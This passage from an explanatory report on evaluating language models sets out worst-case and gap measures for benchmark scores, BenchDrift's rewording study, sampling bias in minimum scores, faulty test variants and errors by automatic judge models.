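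Parupudi also calculated item-level scores by varying one part of the space at a time and keeping everything else at the reference. On average, the models answered 59.8% of the items correctly in all six option orders, 39.6% in all four prompt formats, and 31.4% under both ways of reading the answer (from the reply and from the probabilities). The last comparison used only three configurations, the reference and two based on probabilities, so each item had the fewest chances to fail, yet the most items failed. Option order had the smallest effect of the three, and it is the only one an evaluator controls by shuffling the options while leaving the scoring method open.

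First place depended on the configuration too. Gemma4-31b came first in 16 of the 26 configurations and Qwen3-14b in eight, usually by a wide margin. Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b led one each, by one item and three items respectively, margins too small to count as real leads. Gemma4-31b won all 12 configurations with the two plainer lettered formats, and Qwen3-14b won all six that numbered the options.

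Headline differences between neighbouring models came almost entirely from unstable items. Parupudi took each pair of neighbours in the headline ranking and kept only the items on which neither model's result changed across the 26 configurations. Five of the 11 pairs then had identical results, four differed on a single item, and two had differences that cancelled out. Only 72 to 336 items per pair remained, so the comparison could have missed small but real differences in ability. Unstable items also matter when shortening a benchmark to save money. The usual method keeps the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. On the 100 best items by this measure, an average of 96% of models changed their result in some configuration, compared with 85% over all items.

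### How far the grid's results extend

The grid covers only four-option multiple-choice questions and open-weight models of moderate size, and Parupudi does not claim that the largest commercial models would show the same drops. Each model ran once per configuration with random sampling switched off, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs.

The two most debatable configurations score by likelihood, meaning the harness picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of reading a reply. Common evaluation software does this by default, but a reader may think it unfair to a chat model, which people use only through its replies. Parupudi concedes that such a reader would drop both configurations and see a smaller effect.

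Without the likelihood configurations, Qwen3-14b would still have the best worst-case score, because it never scored below 55.9% in the published results. Every other model scored 52.5% or less in one configuration with numbered options, where Qwen3-14b scored 60.1% and the runner-up, Llama3.3-70b, scored 52.5%. Gemma4-31b's worst-case score would therefore still be no higher than 52.5%.

The same records support the finding that models have different weak points. Gemma4-12b's minimum of 28.4%, the lowest score in the grid, came from likelihood scoring. Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b scored about 60% or more under both likelihood configurations, and their minimums, 52.0% and 47.6%, came when the harness read their replies.

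Some of the low scores may reflect failure to follow the answer format more than lack of knowledge. Parupudi limited replies to eight tokens, which is enough for a letter or a number, and marked any reply without a readable label as wrong. The reference prompt asks for "the letter only", while the prompt with numbered options ends with "Answer (1-4):". A model that began with an explanation could be marked wrong even if it knew the answer. Parupudi counted the unreadable replies for each item but did not separate them from wrong answers in the analysis. An evaluator who wants to know what to fix should report the two separately.

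In the reference configuration, the correct answer to every TruthfulQA item is the first option, because of how Parupudi built the four-option version. The main findings hold without those 679 items, but the number of models that rank first in at least one configuration drops from four to three.

### Minimums over tasks

A leaderboard that combines several benchmarks can also use the minimum as its score, treating each benchmark as a group of items. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, call this "weakest-link" aggregation. In their example, a system scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The mean is a respectable 0.79, but the minimum of 0.41 shows that the system often gets its facts wrong.

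HELM Lite, one of Stanford University's public HELM leaderboards, scores 54 models on ten scenarios, which include school mathematics, medical questions, legal reasoning and translation. None of the five models with the highest mean scores was among the five with the highest minimum scores, and one model moved 21 places between the two rankings. The rankings were still similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, so the choice of score mattered most for identifying the best models.

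On HELM Capabilities, a smaller leaderboard with 22 models and five scenarios, four of the top five were the same under both methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of hard math problems.

The HELM Lite result is hard to interpret because the ten scenarios are not all scored on the same scale. Translation uses BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Many good translations share few of them, so a BLEU score of 0.26 does not mean that the model failed 74% of the time. Gilda and Gilda name the translation score of 0.26 as one of the weak links, while the top models score above 0.9 on some other scenarios. If translation is the lowest score for most models, ranking models by their minimum mostly ranks them by translation. An evaluator can avoid this by declaring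 a required score for each scenario and reporting the largest shortfall, or by taking minimums only over scenarios with the same kind of score.

Gilda and Gilda recommend taking the minimum score when one failure makes the other qualities worthless, as when a coherent reply is false or a helpful one is dangerous. For qualities that fail independently, such as performance in English and in Spanish, they prefer a method that gives credit for both. That advice works for a single overall judgement, but a person who speaks only Spanish doesn't benefit from good performance in English, so a company with Spanish-speaking customers still needs the worst-group score.

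Even where one failure ruins a reply, the minimum can overstate the share of acceptable replies. If 80% of replies are factual and 80% are coherent, the minimum is 80%, but the share that are both could be as low as 60% because, as with configurations, the failures may fall on different items. An evaluator who needs every reply to pass both tests should count the replies that do, which requires results for individual items, not just leaderboard averages.

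Between the minimum and the mean lie many possible compromises. Gilda and Gilda describe them with the ordered weighted average, which sorts the scores from highest to lowest and gives each position a weight:

$$\text{OWA} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, s_{(i)}, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i} w_i = 1.$$

Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. Equal weights on the last *k* positions give the tail mean. Gilda and Gilda summarise the weights in a "pessimism" value, which is 1 for the minimum, 0.5 for the mean and 0 for the maximum. For a tail mean it works out as

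$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k-1}{2(n-1)},$$

so averaging the worst three of ten scenarios has a pessimism of 0.89. The value does not determine the weights, however. Half the weight on the best score and half on the worst also gives 0.5, just as the mean does. A report should therefore publish the weights themselves. The authors' central demand is that whoever combines the scores should state the method, and the HELM comparison supports it. They describe their work as a position paper without large-scale tests, and it contains no evidence that ranking by the minimum leads to better decisions.

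### A measure of evenness

A benchmark can also hide weak subjects within a single average. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY, which shows how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. The method first sorts the items into *k* subdomains. For subdomain *g*, let *x_g* be the model's accuracy, *w_g* its share of the items, and *μ* the accuracy over the whole benchmark. Each subdomain gets a closeness value, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the overall accuracy and falls towards 0 as the two move apart:

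$$K_g = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{x_g-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right).$$

The width *b* sets how quickly the value falls, and the method derives it from the typical spread of that model's own accuracies. The next step multiplies closeness by size and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread, divided by its largest possible value:

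$$p_g = \frac{w_g K_g}{\sum_h w_h K_h}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{g} p_g \log p_g.$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant inside the logarithm so that its argument is never zero. *H* is close to 1 when the subdomains are similar in size and the model does about equally well in each. It falls when a few subdomains are much larger than the rest, or when accuracy in many of them is far from the average.

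Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They then removed items that were too similar to others, which usually made the benchmarks more even. The models' average accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY, but often shifted by a statistically significant amount on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. The pattern held when they removed the same fraction of items, between 10% and 50%, from every benchmark. An average from a benchmark with low HARMONY therefore depends more on how many items of each kind its designers included.

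HARMONY measures how evenly a model performs across subdomains, not how well it does in its weakest one. A model that scores 20% in each of four equal subdomains has a perfect HARMONY of 1. A model that scores 70%, 80%, 80% and 90% has a HARMONY of about 0.79, although its weakest subdomain is 50 points better. The measure also treats an unusually good subdomain like an unusually bad one, since both are far from the average. Real models showed a similar pattern on college physics questions from MMLU. Qwen3-8B had a higher HARMONY than the larger Qwen3-14B (0.815 versus 0.789) but a much lower score in its weakest subdomain (17.6% versus 57.1%). Part of that contrast may come from the grouping, because the method normally sorts the items into subdomains separately for each model.

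Separate groupings also make the method awkward for a declared test space, where the groups have to exist before scoring. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried one fixed grouping for all models, based on the text of the items. The resulting HARMONY values correlated at 0.90 with the originals and differed from them by 0.109 on average. An evaluator could declare this grouping and report the worst-group score over it beside HARMONY, but would first need to merge very small groups. In the physics example, the models' electromagnetism scores are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests a group of about six questions, where a single answer moves the score by almost 17 points.

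## Computing the gap from the headline score

The gap is the headline score minus a worst-case score. In the invented five-item table, the headline score is 0.8 and the worst-configuration score is 0.6, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The item-level worst-case score is 0.2, which gives a gap of 60 percentage points. Evaluators need to state which worst-case score they subtracted and whether they give the gap in points or as a fraction of the headline score.

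### Points, percentages and retained shares

With *H* for the headline score and *W* for the worst-case score, there are three common forms:

$$\text{absolute gap} = H-W, \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{H-W}{H}, \qquad \text{retained share} = \frac{W}{H}.$$

The relative gap and the retained share add up to 1. In the example, the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6, so the relative gap is 25% and the retained share is 75%.

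*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) calls the relative form "Relative Degradation", and *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) calls it "Robust Drop". *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for reading charts, bases its robustness score partly on the retained share, so the same drop in points counts more against a model that started lower. These measures usually compare the headline score with the score on altered inputs rather than with the minimum over a declared space, so readers should check what *W* is before comparing figures.

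A drop of "3%" is also ambiguous, because it can mean three percentage points or 3% of the headline score. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) reworded each MMLU question and compared the scores on the two versions. GPT-5-mini fell from 90.56% to 88.35%, which they list as a drop of 2.44%. That is the relative drop, and the absolute drop is 2.21 points. The two figures are close when the headline score is high, but a fall from 20% to 10% is an absolute drop of 10 points and a relative drop of 50%.

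### Low headline scores and lucky guesses

The absolute gap can't be larger than the headline score, so a weak system always has a small one. The relative gap can be large for a weak system even if it loses only a few problems. A model that solves 10 of 500 problems has a headline score of 2%, and each of those 10 it loses in the worst case adds 10 percentage points to the relative gap. At a headline score of zero, the relative gap is undefined.

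*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) points out that calculating the relative gap for each item and then averaging causes serious difficulty. If a model gets the original question wrong and a reworded version right, the item's relative gap is undefined because the original score is zero. Skipping such items leaves out the cases where rewording helped. The measure is also lopsided for scores between 0 and 1, because a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5% while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 700%. Averaging the scores first and then dividing avoids most of these problems.

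Ackerman and colleagues prefer Cohen's *h*, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. Divided by π and written so that a drop is positive, it is

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arcsin\sqrt{H}-\arcsin\sqrt{W}\right).$$

This measure is defined at zero, has the same size in both directions, and is at most 1, but few readers can picture what a value of 0.4 means.

Guessing distorts the relative gap too. Suppose a model's score on four-option questions falls from 40% to 25%. The retained share is 62.5%, which sounds moderate, but 25% is what random guessing would produce, so the model has lost everything it could do beyond guessing. The usual remedy rescales each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. With *g* for the chance level,

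$$s' = \frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

*MuseBench* (2026) and *FactoryBench* (2026) both correct their scores in this way. In the example, the corrected headline score is 0.2 and the corrected worst case is 0, so the relative gap is 100%. Putting the corrected scores into the formulas gives

$$H'-W' = \frac{H-W}{1-g}, \qquad \frac{H'-W'}{H'} = \frac{H-W}{H-g}.$$

With four options, the correction increases every absolute gap by a third, so it never changes which model has the larger absolute gap. It can change the order of the relative gaps, though it doesn't for these two models in Parupudi's grid: Llama3.2-3b's relative gap to its worst configuration rises from 28% to 51%, and Gemma4-31b's from 65% to 91%.

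The correction also weakens Cohen-Inger and colleagues' finding that more accurate models tend to lose more when someone rewords the questions. Gemma-2B lost 1.86% of its correct answers, and the more accurate Gemma-27B lost 3.45%. If we subtract the correct answers each model would get on average by guessing, the losses are about 4% and 5%.

The evaluator has to use the right chance level. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how its Open LLM Leaderboard subtracted the random baseline from each score and rescaled the result. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the leaderboard assumed ten options per question. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions have fewer, and the leaderboard's staff agreed. *MuseBench* avoids the problem by correcting each question for its own number of options.

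An item-level worst-case score has a lower chance level than the headline score. A model that guesses afresh every time has about a one in ten million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times in a row, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025). A pure guesser on four-option questions would therefore have a headline score near 25%, an item-level score near zero and a relative gap of nearly 100%, even though it never knew any of the answers. In such a case the evaluator should correct the headline score for guessing, but not the item-level score.

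But not every weak model guesses anew for each rewording. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with five rewordings of each question. Six of the models had nearly identical scores, between 22% and 27%, on every benchmark. They most likely chose the same option every time. Such a model has no gap under rewording, so its retained share is 100%. If a headline score is at or below chance, the evaluator should not publish a relative figure.

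### Splitting the gap in two

A large gap can arise because the reference configuration was unusually favourable or because the system's performance varies a great deal. The mean score over the declared space, *M*, separates these:

$$H-W = (H-M)+(M-W).$$

In the five-item table, the mean is 0.7 and the headline score is 0.2 above the worst-configuration score. Of that gap, 0.1 comes from a favourable reference configuration and 0.1 from variation. The gap to the item-level worst-case score of 0.2 is 0.6, of which 0.1 comes from the favourable reference configuration and 0.5 from variation.

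Suppose another evaluator had named configuration 3 as the reference. The headline score would be 0.6, the same as the minimum, and the gap would be zero. The split would be −0.1 and 0.1. The system varies as much as before, but the low headline score hides the variation. So a small gap is weak evidence of stability unless the evaluator also publishes the mean.

The mean depends on how the evaluator weights the conditions. Adding three near-copies of an easy configuration would raise the mean without changing the minimum, so the declaration should fix the weights, which are normally equal.

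On average, models seem to score slightly higher on the published wording of a benchmark than on altered versions. Ackerman and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets with typos, changed capitalisation, paraphrases and, for one dataset, irrelevant passages. In every case, the mean score on the altered inputs was 0 to 4 points below the original. Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions for each model and benchmark. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the typical mixture, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Each mixture's score was an average over thousands of questions, so scores varied little between mixtures, and even a small advantage could put the original above them.

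The average can change little even when many individual answers change. When a system moves from the reference to another configuration, its score falls by the share of items it loses minus the share it gains. In the five-item table, configuration 2 loses item C and gains item E, so its average is still 0.8. The item-level worst-case score includes the loss of C but not the gain of E. The average drop of about 2% reported by Cohen-Inger and colleagues could therefore occur alongside a far larger gap when the evaluator takes the minimum over many wordings for each item.

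### BenchDrift's design

In August 2026, Thakur and colleagues at IBM Research published BenchDrift, a method for measuring such losses and gains. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems sampled from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems.

The rewordings vary along four axes. Linguistic changes affect style, referential changes replace names or other entities, pragmatic changes add a setting or persona, and structural changes reorganise the problem.

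For each problem, software first detects features such as numbers, names and headings. It then ranks the four axes by how well they suit the problem and assigns the most variants to the best match. Mistral Large writes the variants, and GPT-OSS-120B discards those that no longer have the original answer. An average of 20.2 variants per problem remained, with a range of 3 to 92, though a later passage in the paper gives roughly 13. Each tested model answered every version once, without random sampling, and Llama-3.3-70B graded the answers.

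Thakur and colleagues use the term "negative drift" for the share of problems that a model gets right in the original wording and wrong in at least one variant. "Positive drift" is the share it gets wrong originally and right in at least one variant. Any problem that a model solves in the original wording either survives every variant or counts as negative drift, so

$$\text{Worst} = \text{Reported} - \text{Negative drift}, \qquad \text{Best} = \text{Reported} + \text{Positive drift}.$$

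"Reported" is the headline score, and "Worst" is the item-level worst-case score over the original and all its variants, so the absolute gap equals the negative drift. The retained share here is the fraction of originally solved problems that the model solved in every wording.

### BenchDrift's results

The best and worst scores differed by an average of 74.7 points across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows seven of these combinations.

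| Model and benchmark | Headline score | Item-level worst-case score | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 93.4% | 38.2% | 55.2 points | 59% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, GSM8K | 86.2% | 15.2% | 71.0 points | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 48.0% | 4.4% | 43.6 points | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU | 81.2% | 23.4% | 57.8 points | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.8% | 14.2% | 40.6 points | 74% |
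| Phi-4, MATH-Hard | 58.8% | 15.2% | 43.6 points | 74% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 0.0% | 9.0 points | 100% |

The choice of gap measure can reverse a comparison. Phi-4 on GSM8K looks about six times as fragile as Mistral-7B on MATH-Hard by absolute gap, but Mistral-7B looks worse by relative gap because it lost all 45 problems it had solved. Cohen's *h*, rescaled as above, is 0.41 for Phi-4 and 0.19 for Mistral-7B, which keeps the order of the absolute gaps but reduces the ratio to about two.

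Some of the MMLU gap may come from lucky guesses that were not repeated. If Mistral-7B guessed afresh each time on the questions it couldn't answer, its headline score of 54.8% would mean it could answer about 40% of the questions without guessing. Its gap would then be about 25 points instead of 40.6. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same correction reduces the gap only from 57.8 to about 51.5 points. GSM8K and MATH-Hard require worked answers, so guessing rarely succeeds.

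The effect of rewording varied widely by type. Breaking a problem into smaller questions made models lose 48.9% of their correct answers, while adding white space made them lose 11.7%. The ranking of types by harm was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Correct answers to which a model had assigned the highest probability held up better, but rewording still turned 18.5% of them into wrong answers.

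Thakur and colleagues don't publish the models' mean accuracy over the variants, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of Phi-4's 55.2 points comes from a favourable original wording and how much from variation between wordings.

### Whether better models lose more

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the models that score highest on a benchmark depend most on its wording. Their main evidence is that net loss (negative drift minus positive drift) rises almost linearly with the headline score across the 24 combinations (correlation 0.98, slope 1.08). Losses exceeded gains in all 12 combinations with a headline score above 60%, and in half of the other 12.

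Much of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that solves 95% of the problems can lose up to 95 points and gain at most 5, while a model that solves 10% can lose only 10 and gain 90. Suppose that every model lost the same share *p* of its correct answers and recovered the same share *q* of its wrong ones. With a headline score of *H*, the balance would be

$$pH - q(1-H) = (p+q)H - q.$$

This is a straight line in *H*, so the correlation would be exactly 1 even though no model was more fragile than another. A correlation of 0.98 therefore can't show that better models are more fragile.

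The slope is more informative. Over all 24 combinations, the models lost 77% of their correct answers and recovered 71% of their wrong ones. If those shares were the same for every combination, the slope would be 1.48. The actual slope is lower because combinations with higher headline scores lost a smaller share of their correct answers. The relative gap falls from 100% at the lowest headline scores to about 60% at the highest, and its correlation with the headline score is −0.88. On GSM8K, the two best models lost about 60% of their correct answers and the three weakest lost 91% to 97%. The pattern is weak on MMLU, where every model lost between 71% and 88%.

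So stronger models had more correct answers to lose, but each correct answer was usually more likely to stay correct. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different experiment in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They ran nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that varied the wording, number of worked examples, sampling temperature and amount of random noise in the prompt. They measured the share of examples on which a model gave the same answer every time. A model's accuracy predicted 92.4% of the variation in that share.

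An accurate model will repeat its answers fairly often even if its errors fall at random, so they also calculated how consistent each model would be in that case. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the models classify as positive or negative, random errors would give 33% to 54% consistency, but the models achieved 81% to 94%. One weakness of their measure is that it counts a model that repeats the same wrong answer as consistent. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, also found that higher mean scores went with smaller spreads (*R*² = 0.70). Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary.

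Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it improves along with accuracy, but their own results give a reason to keep measuring it. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B had almost the same accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller on 56%, a difference that can't be seen in the headline scores. Their changes to the prompts were also mild compared with BenchDrift's. BenchDrift's stronger changes may explain why Phi-4 kept only 41% of its correct answers on GSM8K.

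### How reliable BenchDrift's figures are

When Thakur and colleagues used other models in the supporting roles, average negative drift fell from 45.9% to 36.2%, 34.5% or 34.0%, depending on the models used. They say these shifts are within the confidence intervals for individual results, but those intervals are at most ±4.4 points.

Replacing only the model that wrote the variants changed the average gap by 1.7 points. Keeping that model but replacing both the one that checked the variants and the one that marked the answers reduced the gap by 9.7 points, so about a fifth of it depended on the checking and marking. Each version's fragility ranking correlated at 0.98 or more with the main version's, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

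Thakur and colleagues call the missing human check the most important open question about their exact numbers. Automatic checkers that agree with one another may all miss the same errors. The marking model might also mark replies to the original wording more leniently than replies to a variant, which would inflate the losses. The list of rewordings includes types named "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which could change the task, so the results depend heavily on the automatic check catching such changes.

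Human review is feasible at this scale. Cohen-Inger and colleagues reviewed about 20% of their MMLU rewordings by hand, focusing on those that automatic checks had flagged. People validated every released variant in *GSM-SEM*, a set of rewritten GSM8K problems, and all 14 models tested still did worse on them than on the originals. That supports the direction of BenchDrift's result but not the size of its gaps. BenchDrift also covers only questions with a single checkable answer, so its figures may not apply to summaries or other long replies.

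### Which figures to publish

An evaluator should publish the headline score, the named worst-case score, the absolute gap between them and the mean over the declared space. For the five-item table, the evaluator would report a headline score of 80%, a worst-configuration score of 60%, a gap of 20 points and a mean of 70%.

The absolute gap is the best main figure because it is defined even when the headline score is zero and divides neatly into two parts. Readers can calculate the relative gap, the retained share and both parts of the split from the published scores, but they can't recover the scores from a relative gap alone, since a 50% gap could be a fall from 90% to 45% or from 2% to 1%.

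For multiple-choice tests, the evaluator should report the chance level so that readers can correct for guessing. If the worst-case score is item-level, the evaluator should also report the share of items the system gained, as BenchDrift does, because the gap counts only losses.

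## Allowing for sampling error, incomplete search and faulty tests

The lowest score an evaluator finds can make a system look better or worse than it is. The score can be too high if the evaluator tests only part of the space, because the worst configuration may be among those left out. Random error tends to make it too low, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly through bad luck. The two errors have separate causes, so evaluators can't count on them to cancel out.

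### When the search misses the worst case

Suppose one of 26 configurations is much worse than the rest and the evaluator tests ten of them at random. The chance of missing the bad one is 16 in 26, or 62%. In a space too large to list, such as all acceptable rewordings of a question, the evaluator can work with shares instead. If a share *p* of the space is bad, then *n* independent random draws all miss it with probability

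$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 299 draws, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from the worst 1% of the space. But such a draw doesn't show how low the other scores in that 1% go.

No such formula covers a guided search, in which software uses each result to choose the next attempt, so readers have to rely on the search budget (the method and number of attempts) stated in the declaration. A plot of the lowest score found against the number of attempts also helps, because if the curve was still falling when the budget ran out, the search was probably too short. Two systems' minimums are comparable only if the evaluator searched equally hard on both.

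### Why the minimum of noisy scores is too low

Suppose a system's true accuracy is 0.80 in all 26 configurations, and the evaluator scores each configuration on its own 100 items. The standard error of each score is 0.04. The lowest of 26 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.98 standard errors below the mean, so

$$E[\min] \approx 0.80 - 1.98 \times 0.04 \approx 0.72.$$

The evaluator would report a gap of about eight points for a system that has none. With 1,000 items per configuration, the expected minimum is about 0.775. Noise of this size can't explain the gaps in Parupudi's fragility grid, most of which are tens of points, measured over 3,679 items.

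Evaluators usually run the same items in every configuration, which makes the bias smaller. An unusually hard set of items then lowers all 26 scores together instead of pushing one below the others. If *σ* is the standard error and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same item in different configurations, the expected minimum for a true accuracy of *p* is roughly

$$p - 1.98\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

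With a correlation of 0.75, the expected minimum in the example rises from 0.72 to 0.76. With a correlation of 1, all 26 scores are identical and the bias disappears, although they may all still be too low or too high because of the items drawn.

The same effect distorts leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) explain that among equally good models, the scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the score shared by the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks.

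Sampling error especially affects worst-group scores, because each group has its own items and some groups are small. If a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups of six questions, the expected worst-group score is about 53%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of differences between groups are biased because they ignore sampling error. Dropping the small groups would reduce the bias, but it could exclude the people the test was meant to protect. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) constructs confidence bounds that hold for every group at once. Simple bounds would have to be very wide to cover the small groups, so the method adjusts for group size.

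### Old questions or new ones

The sampling error in a score depends on whether the claim covers only the questions in the test or also similar questions outside it. NIST AI 800-3, a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in February 2026, distinguishes the two cases. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

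In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 99 programming problems, running 16 models five times on each problem under each of two prompts. An evaluator who treated a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent would get an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99.

Repeated runs also did little to narrow the interval for new problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 79.7% of the problems, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs to measure how much results vary, then using the rest of the budget for more problems. They used a low sampling temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher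 temperatures. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that turning off random sampling does not guarantee identical results.

NIST AI 800-3 also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the chance of a correct answer from the tested model's ability and the difficulty of each question. In the report's examples, which cover 22 language models on three benchmarks, the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. However, this approach requires extra assumptions, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

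Such a model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. When asked the same question repeatedly, they answered more consistently on the table task. If an evaluator required a correct answer on every run, the models would therefore probably lose more points on the argument task.

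An evaluator could extend the method by adding a random term for each configuration. This would pull extreme scores towards the mean and so offset some of the bias in the minimum. It would also raise the score of a configuration that really is much worse than the others, so the report should still give the raw minimum.

### More variants, lower item-level scores

An item-level worst-case score depends heavily on how many variants each item has. If a system has an independent 95% chance of success on each variant, it gets all 20 variants of an item right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The table shows how this figure changes with the number of variants. The last column gives the share of items with at least one faulty variant if 1% of variants are faulty.

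| Variants per item | Items correct on every variant | Items with a faulty variant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% |
| 20 | 36% | 18% |
| 92 | 1% | 60% |

The table covers the same range as BenchDrift. Real scores usually fall more slowly than those in the table, because failures cluster on hard items. If the same 5% of items accounted for every failure, the item-level score would be 95% no matter how many variants the evaluator added.

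The simplest remedy is to give every item the same number of variants. If the numbers already differ, the evaluator can calculate what would happen with *k* variants drawn at random from each item. For an item with *M* variants, of which the system fails *f*, the chance that all *k* pass is

$$\binom{M-f}{k}\bigg/\binom{M}{k}.$$

An item with 40 variants and two failures would count as 0.24 of a success at *k* = 20. Evaluators can average these values over all items to get an item-level score that they can compare between test sets.

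Repeated runs matter more for a worst-case score than for an average. If the evaluator runs each variant three times and counts it as passed when at least two answers are correct, the 36% in the example becomes 86%. The 36% figure applies to users who get a single reply to each question. The majority rule is better for finding wordings on which the system reliably fails, since it filters out most chance failures.

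### Faulty variants

A variant is faulty if the rewording changed the correct answer but the answer key stayed the same. With 20 variants per item and a fault rate of 1%, about 18% of items have at least one faulty variant. A perfect system would then have an item-level score of about 82%, but a mean of 99% over all variants. The worst-configuration score falls most if the faults are concentrated in one configuration. If they all come from one of 20 rewording rules, a fifth of that rule's variants are faulty, and its score could be 20 points too low.

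The evaluator therefore needs strict rules about what may change. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method stay the same. Under this rule, switching from lettered options to free text creates a separate condition, and averaging over more wordings won't remove the effect of the switch.

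People should then check a random sample of variants, but a modest sample proves little. If they find no faults in 299 variants, the true fault rate could still be 1%, with faults in 18% of the items. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the items are affected, they would need to check roughly 1,170 variants and find no faults.

Reviewing the variants that a system failed is more efficient, because only those can lower its score. Reviewers who know that the system failed these variants may be tempted to excuse it, so the evaluator should mix in variants the system passed and hide the results from reviewers. The evaluator should remove any variant the reviewers reject from the test for every system.

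### Errors by automatic judges

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge to mark replies, and its mistakes also distort the minimum. Let *q*₁ be the share of correct replies that the judge accepts, *q*₀ the share of wrong replies it rejects, and *θ* the true accuracy. The expected measured score is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

With *q*₁ = 0.95 and *q*₀ = 0.90, a true headline score of 90% appears as 86.5% and a true worst-configuration score of 30% appears as 35.5%, so the measured gap is 51 points instead of 60. At item level, the same judge widens the measured gap. If its errors are independent, a system that answers all 20 variants correctly gets 20 correct marks only 36% of the time.

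Testing more items does not help, because judge bias comes from the measuring method and not from the sample, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's error rates on replies with known marks and then solving the equation for the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

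This correction works badly if the judge is inaccurate or is more accurate for one system than another. In a test on biology questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that two judges marked one model's replies much more accurately than another's. Both the raw scores and a correction of this kind ranked the models in the wrong order, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. A judge's accuracy might also differ between configurations, so the evaluator should measure the judge's error rates separately for the reference and the worst configuration.

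*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software for testing judges and reports results for four of them. The software changes replies in ways that should not affect the mark, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, and in ways that should reverse it. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. On HarmBench, a test of harmful replies, the judges gave the expected mark 68% of the time on unchanged copies, 72% on paraphrases and only 50% to 62% after layout changes. On FORTRESS, a test of resistance to misuse, they caught only half of the replies that the software had rewritten to reverse the correct mark.

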